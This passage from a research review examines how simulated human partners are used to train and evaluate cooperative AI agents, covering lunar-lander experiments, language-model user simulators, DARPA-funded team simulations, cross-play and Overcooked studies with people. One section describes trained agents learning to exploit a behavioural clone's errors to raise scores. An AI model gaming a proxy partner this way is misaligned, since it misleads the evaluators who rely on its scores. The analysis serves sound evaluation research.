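| Processing | 80–110 ms | The partner receives an outdated view of the game |
| Motor | 60–80 ms | The chosen key press takes effect late |
| Recovery | 120–150 ms | The partner cannot start another action yet |

The delays vary around these averages. Each time the partner commits to a new key press, the software draws a delay from a bell curve with an extra tail of longer values, the usual model of human reaction times. Releasing a key doesn't trigger a new draw, because stopping an action takes less thought than starting one. Every press lasts at least 80 ms.

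If the craft starts to tip left, a typical partner detects the tilt about 95 ms later, and its correction takes effect about 70 ms after that. By then the craft has tipped further, so a correction sized for the earlier tilt is too small. The partner must then wait for its recovery period to end before it can try again.

People also miss small changes. According to Weber's law, they notice a change only when it is large enough in proportion to what they were already seeing. The software applies this rule to the craft's horizontal speed, vertical speed and tilt. It stores the last value that the partner registered and keeps supplying it until the true value has moved away by at least a threshold:

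speed threshold = max(0.02, w_v · |last speed|)

tilt threshold = w_θ · (|last tilt| + 1)

Tilt is in radians. The fraction w_v lies between 7 and 11 per cent, and w_θ between 4.5 and 8 per cent. Simmons and colleagues took these ranges from experiments on human vision. Each formula includes a minimum because a strictly proportional rule would let the partner notice minute changes whenever the craft was nearly still. People are especially good at judging angles close to vertical or horizontal, so the tilt threshold falls to half its usual value within 10 degrees of these directions and to a quarter within 2 degrees.

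For a partner in the middle of both ranges, the threshold near upright is about 0.9 degrees. If the craft tips by a tenth of a degree per frame, it seems still to this partner for nine frames, or 180 ms, and then appears to jump. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the speed of rotation passes through unfiltered, so a partner could use it to work out the hidden tilt.

Simmons and colleagues vary these limits to create 45 partners. Each partner gets its own three average delays and one random number that sets both w_v and w_θ, so a partner that perceives speed accurately also perceives angles accurately. The partner first learns to fly alone, operating all the engines under its own limits. They then freeze it and let it control only the side thrusters. The teammate operates the main engine and trains with a partner drawn at random each episode.

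Simmons and colleagues considered varying the partners' rewards instead, so that some would prefer risk, fuel economy or caution. They grant that this approach has improved teamwork with people, but object that the designer then decides in advance how people differ, which pushes the partners into artificial niches instead of reproducing the variety among people. They also point out that scientists can measure reaction times but can't directly observe preferences.

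The argument about measurement is good, but people also differ in their preferences. A population in which everyone wants the same thing includes neither Yu and colleagues' tomato cook, who has no trouble with reaction times, nor a quick but cautious pilot, so a teammate trained with that population gets no practice in recognising them. The designer still has to judge which limits to include and which signals to filter.

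These partners can make the errors of a person whose hands and eyes lag behind the game. They can correct late, overcorrect, miss slow drifts and hold keys a little too long, but they don't misunderstand the controls. Unlike a newcomer, who also has these delays, they have learned to compensate for them during training, which lasted up to 2.5 million frames, or almost 14 hours of flying at normal speed. In a small comparison with people, the partners' side-thruster presses were about as long as human ones, but the partners lacked people's preference for one side.

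The partners also do not respond directly to their teammate. They observe the craft but not the main engine, whereas a human player would see its exhaust. Simmons and colleagues left this out deliberately, because a partner with perfect information about every engine burst would react faster than any person, and the teammate would come to depend on that speed. They suggest that a better version would let the partner notice the engine occasionally, with the same delays and thresholds that apply to its other observations.

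### Giving the part to a language model

In some tasks, such as planning a holiday together, partners have to exchange messages. Reaction times matter little in these tasks, and a formula for choosing actions or a key-press delay cannot predict what a person would write. Researchers instead use a user simulator, a language model that plays the human user. The model's internal settings usually stay the same, and a surrounding program makes it behave like a particular person through the text it sends the model at each step.

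That text has up to four parts. A profile describes who the person is. A memory contains earlier events, and the program usually retrieves only the ones relevant to the moment. Hidden information covers goals or facts that the person knows and the teammate doesn't. A list of permitted actions limits what the model may do next, so that the program can turn the model's written answer into a move in the task.

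*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) uses most of these parts in three office tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and drawing conclusions from a table of data. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o plays the user. For each of the roughly 100 cases per task, the researchers prepared notes with extra knowledge or preferences that only the simulated user receives. The AI agent starts with a general request and has to find out the rest, for example by asking which cities the user would like to see.

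The two partners work in a partly shared workspace. In the travel task, both can read and edit the draft plan, but only the partner who ran a search can see its results. Besides using the task's tools, each partner can send a message or wait. They don't take turns, and either may send several messages in a row.

This freedom creates a problem for a program, which can't casually monitor the screen as a person does. Shao and colleagues solve it with notifications. A change to the shared part of the workspace alerts both partners, a change to a private part alerts only its owner, and a message alerts its recipient. If nothing happens for a set time, everyone gets an alert. Much of a simulated user's timing therefore depends on the notification rules rather than on boredom, impatience or a chance look at the draft.

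The hidden notes guarantee that the agent has something to gain from asking, so they are a good way to test whether it asks at all. A similar side effect is that the simulated user's wishes are written down before the conversation begins. Someone planning a real holiday may not know that they dislike early flights until they see one in the plan, or may want two things that don't fit together. A user simulator could produce such a change of mind only if the researcher wrote it into the notes or the model happened to make it up. Shao and colleagues regard simulation as a useful surrogate that can't fully replace tests with people, and they ran both kinds of session.

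A language model given no profile may well play more like an expert than like an ordinary person. Justus and Baber found this in a grid game in which two hunters can each catch a hare for 1 point or cooperate to catch a stag for 5. They gave each model four distances, from each hunter to the stag and to the nearest hare, and asked for a one-word answer. They compared the models' answers on 15 grid arrangements with those of expert judges and of 30 participants who knew little game theory. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.60 against the experts, while the participants scored 0.07.

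That kind of success makes the models less suitable as stand-ins for ordinary people. Justus and Baber could shift the answers by adding a sentence to the prompt. In one example, an instruction to be risk averse changes the choice from stag to hare. But they had switched off the models' randomness, so the answers varied only when the prompt did. A researcher who wants a realistic mix of cautious and daring partners therefore has to know the mix beforehand.

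### DARPA's simulated teams

DARPA's Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams programme (*EMHAT*) starts from the premise that researchers have studied human teams for over a century but have few methods for evaluating teams that include AI. It aims to simulate varied and realistic people, called "digital twins", using generative AI, expert feedback and AI-assembled knowledge bases. Researchers then place the twins with AI systems in tasks that resemble military operations to find out what such teams can and can't do.

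DARPA names two measures, which are how often the human-machine team completes its task, compared with a baseline, and how well the AI adapts to explicit and implicit behaviour from simulated humans. Explicit behaviour might be a request for help, and implicit behaviour might be a teammate going quiet. Both measures evaluate the team or its AI rather than the realism of the simulated people, so a programme could do well on both with unrealistic partners.

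Aptima, a Massachusetts company, examined realism in a study of trust for DARPA. The researchers began with real chat messages from an earlier DARPA programme, in which people worked on missions with an AI adviser. An exploratory analysis linked joyful language with more trust in the AI's recommendations and sad language with less. The researchers then had five language models (GPT-4o-mini and smaller versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi) write the chat of a simulated team.

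Each model ran with three levels of instruction. The first gave an overview of the mission and described each person's role. The second added the chat log of a real team that had done better than average. The third also gave the outcome of that team's mission and presented the log as an example to follow. Each model completed 20 runs at each level, for a total of 300 runs of 100 messages each. The simulated teams only exchanged messages and did not carry out a mission, so what they wrote could not lead to success or failure.

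All five models wrote more positively than the real team. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the team's level once it had the additional context. The other four used far more subjective language than people did. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes tried to write the whole simulation in a single reply instead of only its own part.

The comparison is fairly weak because the human baseline is a single mission. The log of that mission was also the example in the two fuller sets of instructions, so a model could come closer to the baseline by imitating it. Some models were still too positive with that log in the prompt, which makes their excess cheerfulness more significant. This matters particularly for research on trust. If joyful language goes with trust, as Aptima's own analysis suggests, overly cheerful simulated partners may make people seem readier to trust an AI than they are.

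The Aptima researchers found it hard to simulate difficult people. Language models tend towards polite, socially acceptable behaviour, and their makers' safeguards hinder them from playing hostile or disruptive characters, even in a controlled study. That is unfortunate, because it would be unethical to subject real volunteers to a toxic teammate. The researchers also list experiments that would not be meaningful with simulated people. A language model doesn't see a robot's body or find its face lifelike, and the researchers don't expect it to feel a betrayal as strongly, or for as long, as a person would.

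A later Aptima system, described in *Compound AI for Decision Advantage* (Volkova, Cassani and colleagues, 2025), added profiles and memory. It samples each character's scores for the Big Five personality traits. The scores keep the correlations between traits that large reviews have found, so an extraverted character will usually also be open to new experiences. GPT-4o turns the scores, along with an age, profession and education, into a written profile. The memory stores facts, skills and past events separately.

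Volkova and colleagues ran 64 simulated search-and-rescue missions with teams of a medic, an engineer and a transporter. Only the engineer can clear debris, so the others sometimes have to wait. The researchers set each character's ability and team spirit to high or low. Ability mattered most for engineers and team spirit for medics, and the researchers used these results to give advice on putting teams together.

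The same paper gives a reason to be careful with that advice. Volkova and colleagues mapped the simulated messages alongside those of real people in the same roles, placing similar messages close together. The simulated transporters' messages overlapped most with the human ones, while the simulated engineers' formed an almost entirely separate cluster. The finding about engineers therefore comes from the characters who sounded least like people. Even a close overlap would show only similar wording, and teams that write alike can still make different decisions.

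A second group in the programme, at William & Mary in Virginia, worked on the same kind of mission. FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025) reports about 700 simulations in which two simulated people and one AI agent searched for victims and took them to safety. How the team worked together and whether the mission succeeded depended mainly on how reliable the AI was and how inclined the simulated people were to trust it. With a reliable AI, the teams communicated more efficiently and leaders emerged more easily. Simulated people with a trusting character adapted better and were more emotionally stable.

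These conclusions resemble what a textbook on teamwork would predict, which is a problem because language models have learned from a great deal of writing about trust, and a model told to be trusting will tend to behave as that writing describes. The 700 runs make the results statistically steadier but no more independent of that writing. FAIS Lab reports no comparison with real teams. It also reports that a reliable AI reduced its team's cognitive load, but a language model doesn't get tired or lose track because it has too much to do, so load here can only be inferred from the model's output.

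### Simulated residents for a household robot

In *PACT*, the simulated residents must stay the same characters for days while the robot decides when to help and when to ask. The experiments use five computer-generated homes, and each day runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. in 12 hourly steps.

At every step, a small version of Llama 3.1 receives the resident's profile, Big Five traits, the time, the contents of the home, and the most relevant of the resident's earlier intentions and tasks. The model writes an intention for the hour and divides it into tasks. The easier version of the experiment has three tasks that involve fetching and placing objects, while the harder version has five more open-ended activities. A simulator then animates the resident with movements recorded from real people. The robot watches the first task and has to infer what help the resident needs with the rest. In the easier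 version, it also receives a written description of the first task.

The true intention stays hidden unless the robot asks. If it does, the program replaces the robot's guess with the correct intention, or supplies the task or object that it had missed. The simulated residents therefore never give a vague answer, misunderstand the question or say "whatever you think". They don't get annoyed either, although the study limits how many questions the robot may ask. The researchers charge for questions through a score they call clarification utility:

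U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks questions and helps correctly 60 per cent of the time scores 0.60. If it asks at every second step and its accuracy rises to 80 per cent, its score drops to 0.8 / 1.5, or 0.53. At that rate of asking, it would need an accuracy above 90 per cent to score more than 0.60. Every question counts equally, whether it is the first of the morning or the fifth in an hour.

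Robots that could ask questions generally inferred the residents' intentions and tasks better than those that could not, with the clearest gain in the harder version. More questions weren't always better. A robot that learned when to ask through reinforcement learning was highly accurate with relatively few questions, while one that decided from a few written examples was also accurate but asked the most. The measured benefit of asking is probably larger than it would be in a real home, since every answer was correct and complete. The comparison between robots is more reliable because they all questioned the same residents.

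The evidence that the residents are realistic comes from COOPERA, an earlier study whose simulation method *PACT* adopts. Several of its checks tested whether the simulated people were distinct and consistent. A classifier identified which simulated person had produced a given intention with 99.5 per cent accuracy, and which had produced a given task with 83 per cent accuracy. Real participants recognised the same simulated person across different behaviours 76 per cent of the time and matched behaviour to a description of character 71 per cent of the time. A simulated person's intention for a given hour was also partly predictable from their intentions earlier that day.

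Such checks would catch a simulation in which everyone behaves alike, but they can't show that the simulated people behave like real ones. A score of 99.5 per cent might even suggest that they don't. Real people vary from day to day and share many habits, so their intentions may be harder to tell apart. A robot that learns its resident's character quickly in the simulation could need much longer in a real home.

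COOPERA reports another check that does involve real routines. It collected participants' intentions over several days and scored how close the simulated intentions were to them in meaning, with higher scores being closer. With one standard language tool, simulations based on a matching profile scored 0.81, against 0.55 for a generic prompt and 0.52 for a simulation of somebody else. A second tool gave 0.77, 0.54 and 0.54.

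The profile clearly adds something. The gap between 0.81 and 0.52 is hard to explain by general plausibility, because the simulation of somebody else was plausible too. But the ten residents in the robot experiments have synthetic profiles, so none of them corresponds to a real person. The similarity scores also cover only what people meant to do, so they can't show whether a real person interrupted by a robot's question would answer as clearly as the simulated residents do.

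## Tests without a human teammate

Researchers can test a teammate before any person has worked with it. In cross-play, they pair the trained teammate with simulated partners it did not train with and record the team's score. In a behavioural comparison, they test only the simulated partner, measuring how much its play differs from recorded human play.

One of the two designs measures behavioural fidelity, which is how closely a simulated partner's actions resemble those of people. The other measures predictive validity, which is how well results with simulated partners forecast results with people. Tests with a partner that presses its keys exactly as people do might still rank teammates in the wrong order, if the resemblance lies in details that don't affect a teammate. If a crude partner needs the same kind of help as a person, tests with it might rank teammates correctly.

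### Cross-play in the lunar lander

The results of a cross-play test form a grid with a row for each teammate, a column for each group of partners, and the average score J(π, σ) in each cell. In a matched cell, the test partners come from the same procedure as the teammate's training partners. In the other cells, they come from a different procedure, which is closer to working with a person.

Simmons and colleagues ran such a test with four families of partners in their spacecraft-landing game, where the teammate controls the main engine and the partner controls the side thrusters. The first family is their constrained partners, which have human-like delays and perceptual limits. The second comes from Fictitious Co-Play. The third comes from population-based training, in which each learner practises with frozen members of a population. The fourth is co-trained, meaning that a main-engine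 agent and a side-thruster agent learn together, taking turns every 20,000 steps.

The teammates from the first three methods each trained with 45 partners, so pool size can't explain differences between them. Simmons and colleagues had to alter Fictitious Co-Play because an untrained partner crashes the craft so often that the teammate learns nothing from it. They instead saved partners a third of the way, two thirds of the way and all the way to peak performance.

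They trained ten teammates with each method, because a single training run may do well by luck, and flew each teammate with 15 partners from every family. Even in the matched cells, these partners were new to the teammate, except that the co-trained family included each co-trained teammate's own training partner.

| Teammate's training | Matched family | Three unfamiliar families | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
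| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| Co-training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

The last drop in score is small enough to be due to chance. Only the teammates trained with constrained partners scored higher with unfamiliar families, and Simmons and colleagues call this their clearest result.

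Comparing scores with matched and unfamiliar partners makes constrained training look better than it should, because every kind of teammate did worst with the constrained partners. The constrained-trained teammate is matched with this hardest family, and its unfamiliar partners are the three easier ones. Each rival is matched with an easier family, and its unfamiliar average includes the hardest. The published averages contain enough information to sort the scores by partner instead.

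| Teammate's training | With constrained partners | Average with the other three families |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population-based training | 192.9 | 271.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 182.6 | 265.1 |
| Co-training | 173.5 | 245.8 |

With the partners sorted this way, every teammate scores higher with the other partners than with the constrained ones, and the teammate trained with constrained partners gains the least. Excluding the constrained family from the unfamiliar-partner scores also reduces the loss from 34.9 to about 10 points for population-based training and from 47.6 to about 22 for Fictitious Co-Play.

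Simmons and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a fairer comparison, which tests two teammates only with families that neither trained with. The constrained-trained teammate then scores 4.5 points below population-based training and 4.0 above Fictitious Co-Play, and both gaps could be due to chance. Its 27.5-point lead over co-training is too large to be explained by chance. Averaged over all four families, the three methods that use a pool of partners score 251.7, 250.8 and 244.4, with the constrained-trained teammate in the middle. These results don't support the paper's claim that only its teammates are unaffected by how their training partners were made.

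The constrained-trained teammate did have an advantage when paired with constrained partners. It beat Fictitious Co-Play by 20.8 points and co-training by 29.9, although its 10.5-point lead over population-based training could be due to chance. Of the four teammates, only it had practised with partners of that kind. The advantage would matter a great deal if people fly like constrained partners.

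### How closely the constrained partners fly like people

Simmons and colleagues recruited 20 people who were new to the game from their department and its colleagues. Each person flew alone ten times from fixed starting conditions, and 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents flew from the same ones. Solo flight ensures that any difference comes from the pilot. But it doesn't show how people's flying changes when someone else controls the main engine, which is the behaviour the simulated partners have to reproduce.

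The researchers reduced each pilot's flights to 22 average features, such as how long the pilot held a key, how fast the craft fell and how far it was tilted at the end. They then compared whole groups of pilots by energy distance:

D(X, Y) = 2·E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

E is an average. X and X′ are two pilots drawn at random from one group, Y and Y′ are two from the other, and the bars mean the gap between two pilots' features. The first term measures how far apart the groups are, and the other two subtract the spread within each group. The distance is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution.

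Suppose half of the people hold a key for 200 ms and half for 400 ms, while every agent holds it for 300 ms. A person and an agent always differ by 100 ms, so the first term is 2 × 100 = 200. Two people differ by either 0 or 200 ms, which averages 100, and two agents never differ. The distance is 200 − 100 − 0 = 100, even though the two groups have the same average. If half of the agents also held the key for 200 ms and half for 400 ms, the distance would be zero. Energy distance therefore penalises a set of partners that matches the average person but lacks people's variety.

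The distance from the human pilots was 4.12 for the constrained agents and 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. For comparison, the researchers split the human sample into random halves 2,000 times. The distance between the halves averaged 1.19 and was between 0.57 and 3.03 for 95 per cent of the splits. A population that flew just like people should fall inside that range, but even the constrained agents fall outside it.

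Simmons and colleagues also report that the constrained agents are about 3.5 times as far from people as people are from one another. This ratio depends on the number of pilots tested. The distance between people, 1.19, comes from comparing two halves of the same group, so it reflects chance differences between samples of ten. With more pilots it would probably shrink, and the ratio would grow. The ranking of the two kinds of agent is much more reliable, since the constrained agents were closer to people in 99.9 per cent of resamples.

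Much of the improvement is in how often the agents press the keys. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the constrained agents 1.62 times and the unconstrained agents 6.12 times. The designers built in part of this likeness, because their software imposes a minimum press length and a recovery time. The constraints explain little of the likeness in the craft's final tilt, which the researchers also cite and which no constraint governs. The distribution of final tilts overlapped with the human one by 78 per cent for the constrained agents and 75 per cent for the unconstrained agents.

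On five features the constrained agents were less human than agents with no limits at all, by every measure the researchers used.

| Feature | People | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the side thrusters off | 69.6% | 56.5% | 71.4% |
| Time with every engine off | 45.2% | 31.1% | 44.6% |
| Unpredictability of side-thruster use (bits) | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| Preference for one side | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
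| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The 131 ms in the last row is surprisingly short for the constrained agents, because the software delays their seeing and pressing by a combined 140–190 ms on average. An agent that corrects a tilt that quickly must often have started before it registered that the craft had passed the limit, presumably because it learned to anticipate this during training. The newcomers in the human sample took more than twice as long.

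The constrained agents' scores were also too uniform. People averaged 77 points with a standard deviation of 211, and tended to land either reliably or hardly ever. The agents averaged 109 with a standard deviation of 50. A teammate that trains with these agents will get a lot of practice with middling pilots but little with very poor ones.

Simmons and colleagues have designed a study to test whether cross-play predicts results with people. One hundred participants will each fly 20 times alone, then 20 times with each of the four kinds of teammate, then 20 times alone again. As of their October 2026 paper, the study had ethical approval but had not yet taken place.

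The researchers hypothesize that the constrained-trained teammate will beat all three rivals, but its average cross-play score is level with those of two of them. If the hypothesis holds, the average cross-play score doesn't capture a difference that matters to people. If the study ends in a near tie, the cross-play result was an accurate forecast, and the constrained partners had no advantage over the other pools.

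### Choosing test partners by the help they need

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise the usual choices of test partner in *Overcooked*. They argue that human proxies lack the variety of real players and require new recordings for each new kitchen. Cross-play among agents from different methods can be unfair, because some test partners may closely resemble those that one competitor trained with. Removing these partners doesn't solve the problem, because the competitors then face different tests.

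Newly trained self-play agents are also a weak test of whether a teammate can work with unfamiliar partners. When the researchers trained new partner populations from different random seeds, they behaved much like the old ones, so a teammate can score well with these "unseen" partners without having learned to deal with unfamiliar behavior.

Wang and colleagues instead generate candidate test partners with hidden rewards, much as Yu and colleagues did for training. Each candidate receives the ordinary game reward plus bonuses or penalties for up to three kinds of event, such as picking up a dish. Keeping the game reward discourages sabotage, and the researchers discard candidates that can't deliver a single soup even with a teammate trained for them. Up to 194 candidates per kitchen remain, and the researchers choose up to 30 test partners from these, including some less skilled versions.

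They choose partners that call for different best responses, rather than partners that just behave differently. Two cooks may behave differently but need the same help. For example, one might wait beside the pot and another beside the serving area, while both need somebody to fetch onions. Testing a teammate with both would count one skill twice.

To measure variety, the researchers count how often each best response triggers each game event, then compare these counts for every pair of best responses. They arrange the similarities in a matrix K and prefer sets of partners for which its determinant is large. With two partners and counts scaled to length one, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the similarity between their best responses. It is 0 if the best responses are the same and 1 if they trigger none of the same events.

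The teammate's score with a partner σ is a proportion of what was possible:

score = J(teammate, σ) / J(best response to σ, σ)

The score is the reward a partner earns with the teammate under test, divided by the reward it could earn with an ideal teammate. A clumsy partner that earns 54 of a possible 60 points gives a score of 0.9, while a skilled partner that earns 120 of a possible 240 gives 0.5. The second pair earns more points, but only half of what the skilled partner could have earned with an ideal teammate. Using this score, Wang and colleagues found that existing methods perform worse with expert partners than with moderate ones.

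The overall result is the average of the middle half of the scores. This makes it statistically steadier but leaves out the quarter of partners with whom the teammate does worst. The researchers recommend reporting the spread as well.

They compared the method with results from 145 people, who each played with agents from seven training methods in two kitchens. For five of these methods they ranked the agents by score, once with people and once with each kind of test partner. In Counter Circuit, the ranks were as follows. (Cooperative Open-ended Learning repeatedly adds agents to a population to fill gaps in how well its members work together.)

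| Training method | People | Hidden-reward partners | Human proxy | Self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum Entropy training | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperative Open-ended Learning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Agreement with people** | | **1.00** | **0.60** | **0.10** |

The last row gives Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The human proxy puts two methods two places away from their human rank, so Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120, or 0.60.

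A partner with high behavioural fidelity may still lack predictive validity, and a partner can evidently predict how methods will rank without having learned from people. The proxy learned from human recordings, and Carroll and colleagues found that such clones predict people's moves far better than self-play agents do. The hidden-reward partners used no human data, but they ranked all five methods in the same order as people did.

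The case is suggestive but not conclusive. It rests on five methods, and in Coordination Ring, the only other kitchen with human results, both kinds of partner scored 0.90. Carroll and colleagues' clones were also poor models of people in Counter Circuit, so the proxy's fidelity there was not high. Nobody measured how closely the hidden-reward partners resemble people, so the resemblance may be closer than their construction suggests.

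*ZSC-Eval* favors Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which trains its teammates with partners made in nearly the same way as the test partners. Wang and colleagues object to this kind of advantage in cross-play. It did not visibly distort the result in Counter Circuit, where both the test and people ranked the method first. In Coordination Ring, the test ranked it second and people ranked it third. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a designer has to list the relevant events by hand and is unlikely to think of all of them.

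### How training comes to use a partner's errors

A simulated test partner can produce misleading scores even when the agent has never trained with it. Liang and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a clone of human play can easily exploit a human proxy, because the proxy is also a clone. They therefore did not judge clone-trained agents by their scores with the proxy.

The learning algorithm reinforces whatever moves preceded a high reward, even if the reward depended on the clone doing something that no person would do. The teammate can therefore learn to exploit the clone's errors without any explicit search for them. As the teammate repeats those moves, the pair spends more time in situations where the clone behaves strangely, and the teammate gets more practice at exploiting that behavior.

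The random moves that Carroll and colleagues added to free stuck clones could have this effect. If a teammate blocks a corridor, the clone will soon move away, so the teammate may learn to stay put. But a person may also stay put and wait for the teammate to move.

In general, a teammate's score with the clone has two parts:

J(teammate, clone) = J(teammate, person) + [J(teammate, clone) − J(teammate, person)]

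Training raises the sum regardless of which part grows. Suppose one policy earns 100 points with both the clone and a person, and another earns 130 with the clone but 60 with a person. Training selects the second. If the proxy shares the clone's quirk, the second policy might earn 120 with the proxy, and the test would confirm the wrong choice.

Liang and colleagues' results fit this account in one kitchen, Counter Circuit. With a held-out proxy, the clone-trained agent did about as well as agents trained with the team's generative model of partners. With people, it scored 53.5, while the best generative version scored 91.1. In a second kitchen, where cooks choose between onions and tomatoes, the scores were 85.3 and 93.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

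The researchers didn't identify a particular error that the clone-trained agent was exploiting. The gap in Counter Circuit could also exist because the generative version met more styles of play, since it also trained with partners based on a large artificial population.

The same proxy was more useful for testing teammates that had trained only with artificial partners. Tests with it indicated that adding the generative model would improve three such methods. Scores with people also rose, although one method's gain in Counter Circuit could have been due to chance. Predictive validity therefore depends on which teammates are compared as well as on the proxy, which may rank one set correctly but give misleading results for another that has learned its patterns of behavior.

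### Testing specific situations

Even when tested with better simulated partners, a teammate can earn a good average reward and still fail badly in rare situations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adapting a practice from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for unusual inputs. Each test places the teammate in a chosen *Overcooked* situation and checks whether it does the obviously right thing within a time limit.

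The tests fall into three groups. Some vary the state of the kitchen, for instance by leaving a finished soup on a counter for the teammate to pick up and serve. Others vary the partner, who may block the onion dispenser or keep trying to walk through the square where the teammate is standing. The rest require the teammate to have memory, because it must notice that the partner is standing still or moving at random and take over the partner's jobs.

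The researchers thought up situations to test, then found more by watching trained agents and playing with them. They wrote several versions of each test, with the cooks and objects in slightly different places, because a neural network may pass one version and fail another. As a check, they ran a hand-written planning program, which passed 86, 95 and 75 per cent of the tests in the three groups. None of the agents they trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent.

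They also tested two kinds of simulated person. The first was cloned from recorded play. The second was a version of the planner, fitted to human games, with human failings such as pausing to think. For comparison, they recorded the average reward each earned with a fixed set of partners.

| Simulated person | Average reward | Unusual kitchens | Unusual partners | Partners that need memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
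| Clone | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Fitted planner | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |

The two earn similar average rewards, but the clone failed about four in five of the tests with unusual kitchens. Knott and colleagues designed these tests so that the right move would be obvious to a person. Recordings rarely cover such situations.

The tests also supported a change in training that a researcher looking only at average reward would have rejected. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether clones help only because their erratic play takes the teammate into more situations. Knott and colleagues varied the situations directly by starting each training game from a moment in a recorded human game. Test scores rose in nearly every category, but average reward stayed level for teammates trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners.

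Average reward was misleading in the other direction when the researchers mixed clones and planners in the training pool. The mixed pool produced a considerably higher average reward than clones alone, but about the same test scores. The partners used to measure average reward were also half clones and half planners, which is probably why the mixed pool did so well on that measure. Nearly all of the gain in average reward came from one kitchen, which has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time.

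Knott and colleagues argue that such tests are needed even when people are available, because a study of ordinary size will miss rare situations. When they tried to assess robustness with real players, the players differed too much for them to measure it. But they have not shown that pass rates on the tests predict results with people, because they don't compare the two. A pass rate also doesn't weight tests by how often their situations arise.

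They also discarded situations in which the right move was unclear. For example, if the partner is empty-handed and the kitchen needs both a plate and an onion, fetching either may be correct, depending on what the partner prefers to do. A teammate has to infer the partner's intent to choose well in such situations, so the tests mostly don't measure that ability.

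## Experiments that pair autonomous teammates with people

Scores usually change when a person replaces the simulated partner. The simulation still identifies the best teammate if every score falls by about the same amount, but it fails in its main purpose if the ranking changes. Most experiments with people compare several teammates in the *Overcooked* kitchens, so researchers can check for both kinds of change.

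### Training with a clone or with copies

Carroll and colleagues first tested agents with the human proxy. Agents trained by self-play and agents trained together in a population of three did very well with their own copies but far worse with the proxy. Both kinds struggled to match a behavioural clone, which is a much simpler teammate. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with a clone as its partner usually did better than all of these.

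Some of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy plays worse than a trained agent, which limits what the pair can earn. Carroll and colleagues estimated this limit by training another agent with the proxy. That pair earned less than two self-play agents together, but much more than a self-play agent with the proxy. The self-play agents therefore lost points through poor coordination as well as the proxy's weaker play.

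The researchers then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one game in every kitchen, always with the same agent. About 20 people played with each type: self-play, population and clone-trained. Teams with the clone-trained agent earned more reward than teams with either of the other agents in three kitchens, and about as much as teams with the better of those agents in the other two. The clone-trained agent's overall lead was statistically significant, with p = .01 against the self-play agent and p < .01 against the population agent. In some kitchens, people also earned more reward with the clone-trained agent than pairs of people did together.

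The agent that won in simulation therefore also won with people, though by less. The size of its lead is uncertain because, according to the appendix, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games before the analysis, including many in which people hadn't tried to cook and had instead watched the AI or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play just misses the usual standard of significance (p = .06). The participants knew that their partner was an AI, and the researchers suspect that those who didn't cooperate were trying to find where it would fail. A proxy fitted only to successful human pairs would never have tested the agents this way.

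The researchers also improved their training settings after the study and updated the simulated results, but did not repeat the games with people. The published simulated scores therefore come from slightly different agents than the ones people played with, which could explain some of the narrowing between the simulated results and the results with people.

The clone-trained agent's weaker results with people came in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where the clone was a poor model of human play. The problem could have been spotted earlier, because when the researchers paired clones with themselves, most clones matched an average human player in the other three kitchens but scored well below that level in these two. This check needs no new participants, so it's an easy way to decide which simulated results to distrust, although two kitchens are weak evidence that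 it works in general.

### People learn the agent's habits

In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw people adapt to an awkward teammate, and they suspect this is why the lead shrank. After picking up a soup, the self-play and population agents step right and then down, even when a person is in the way and the agents could go down first. People learn to keep the corner clear, but the human proxy gets in the way as often at the end of the game as at the start.

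Some of the agents' habits are harder for people to work around. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent uses only the top pot. If the person has started filling the bottom one, the agent waits for a soup that nobody is about to serve. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents keep to one direction of travel for each part of the task and repeatedly collide with people until the people give way. The clone-trained agent takes the shortest path when fetching soup but usually lets the person choose the route for carrying onions.

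Carroll and colleagues present these impressions from watching games as speculation. They didn't measure whether scores with self-play agents rose during a game, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

In a larger study, people's adaptation clearly changed how the agents ranked. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested their Cooperative Open-ended Learning method (COLE) in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. They recruited 148 students and analysed data from 130, of whom 70 had never played the video game. Each student played ten one-minute games, two in every kitchen, one with COLE and the other with a rival that the researchers had picked at random from four. After each game, the students rated teamwork, contribution and how well they understood the agent's intentions. At the end, they compared the two partners.

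When paired with the human proxy, COLE scored highest in all five kitchens. When paired with people, it had the highest score and the best ratings in three of them (Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages). It was level with every rival except self-play in Cramped Room, and slightly behind the agent from Maximum Entropy training in Coordination Ring.

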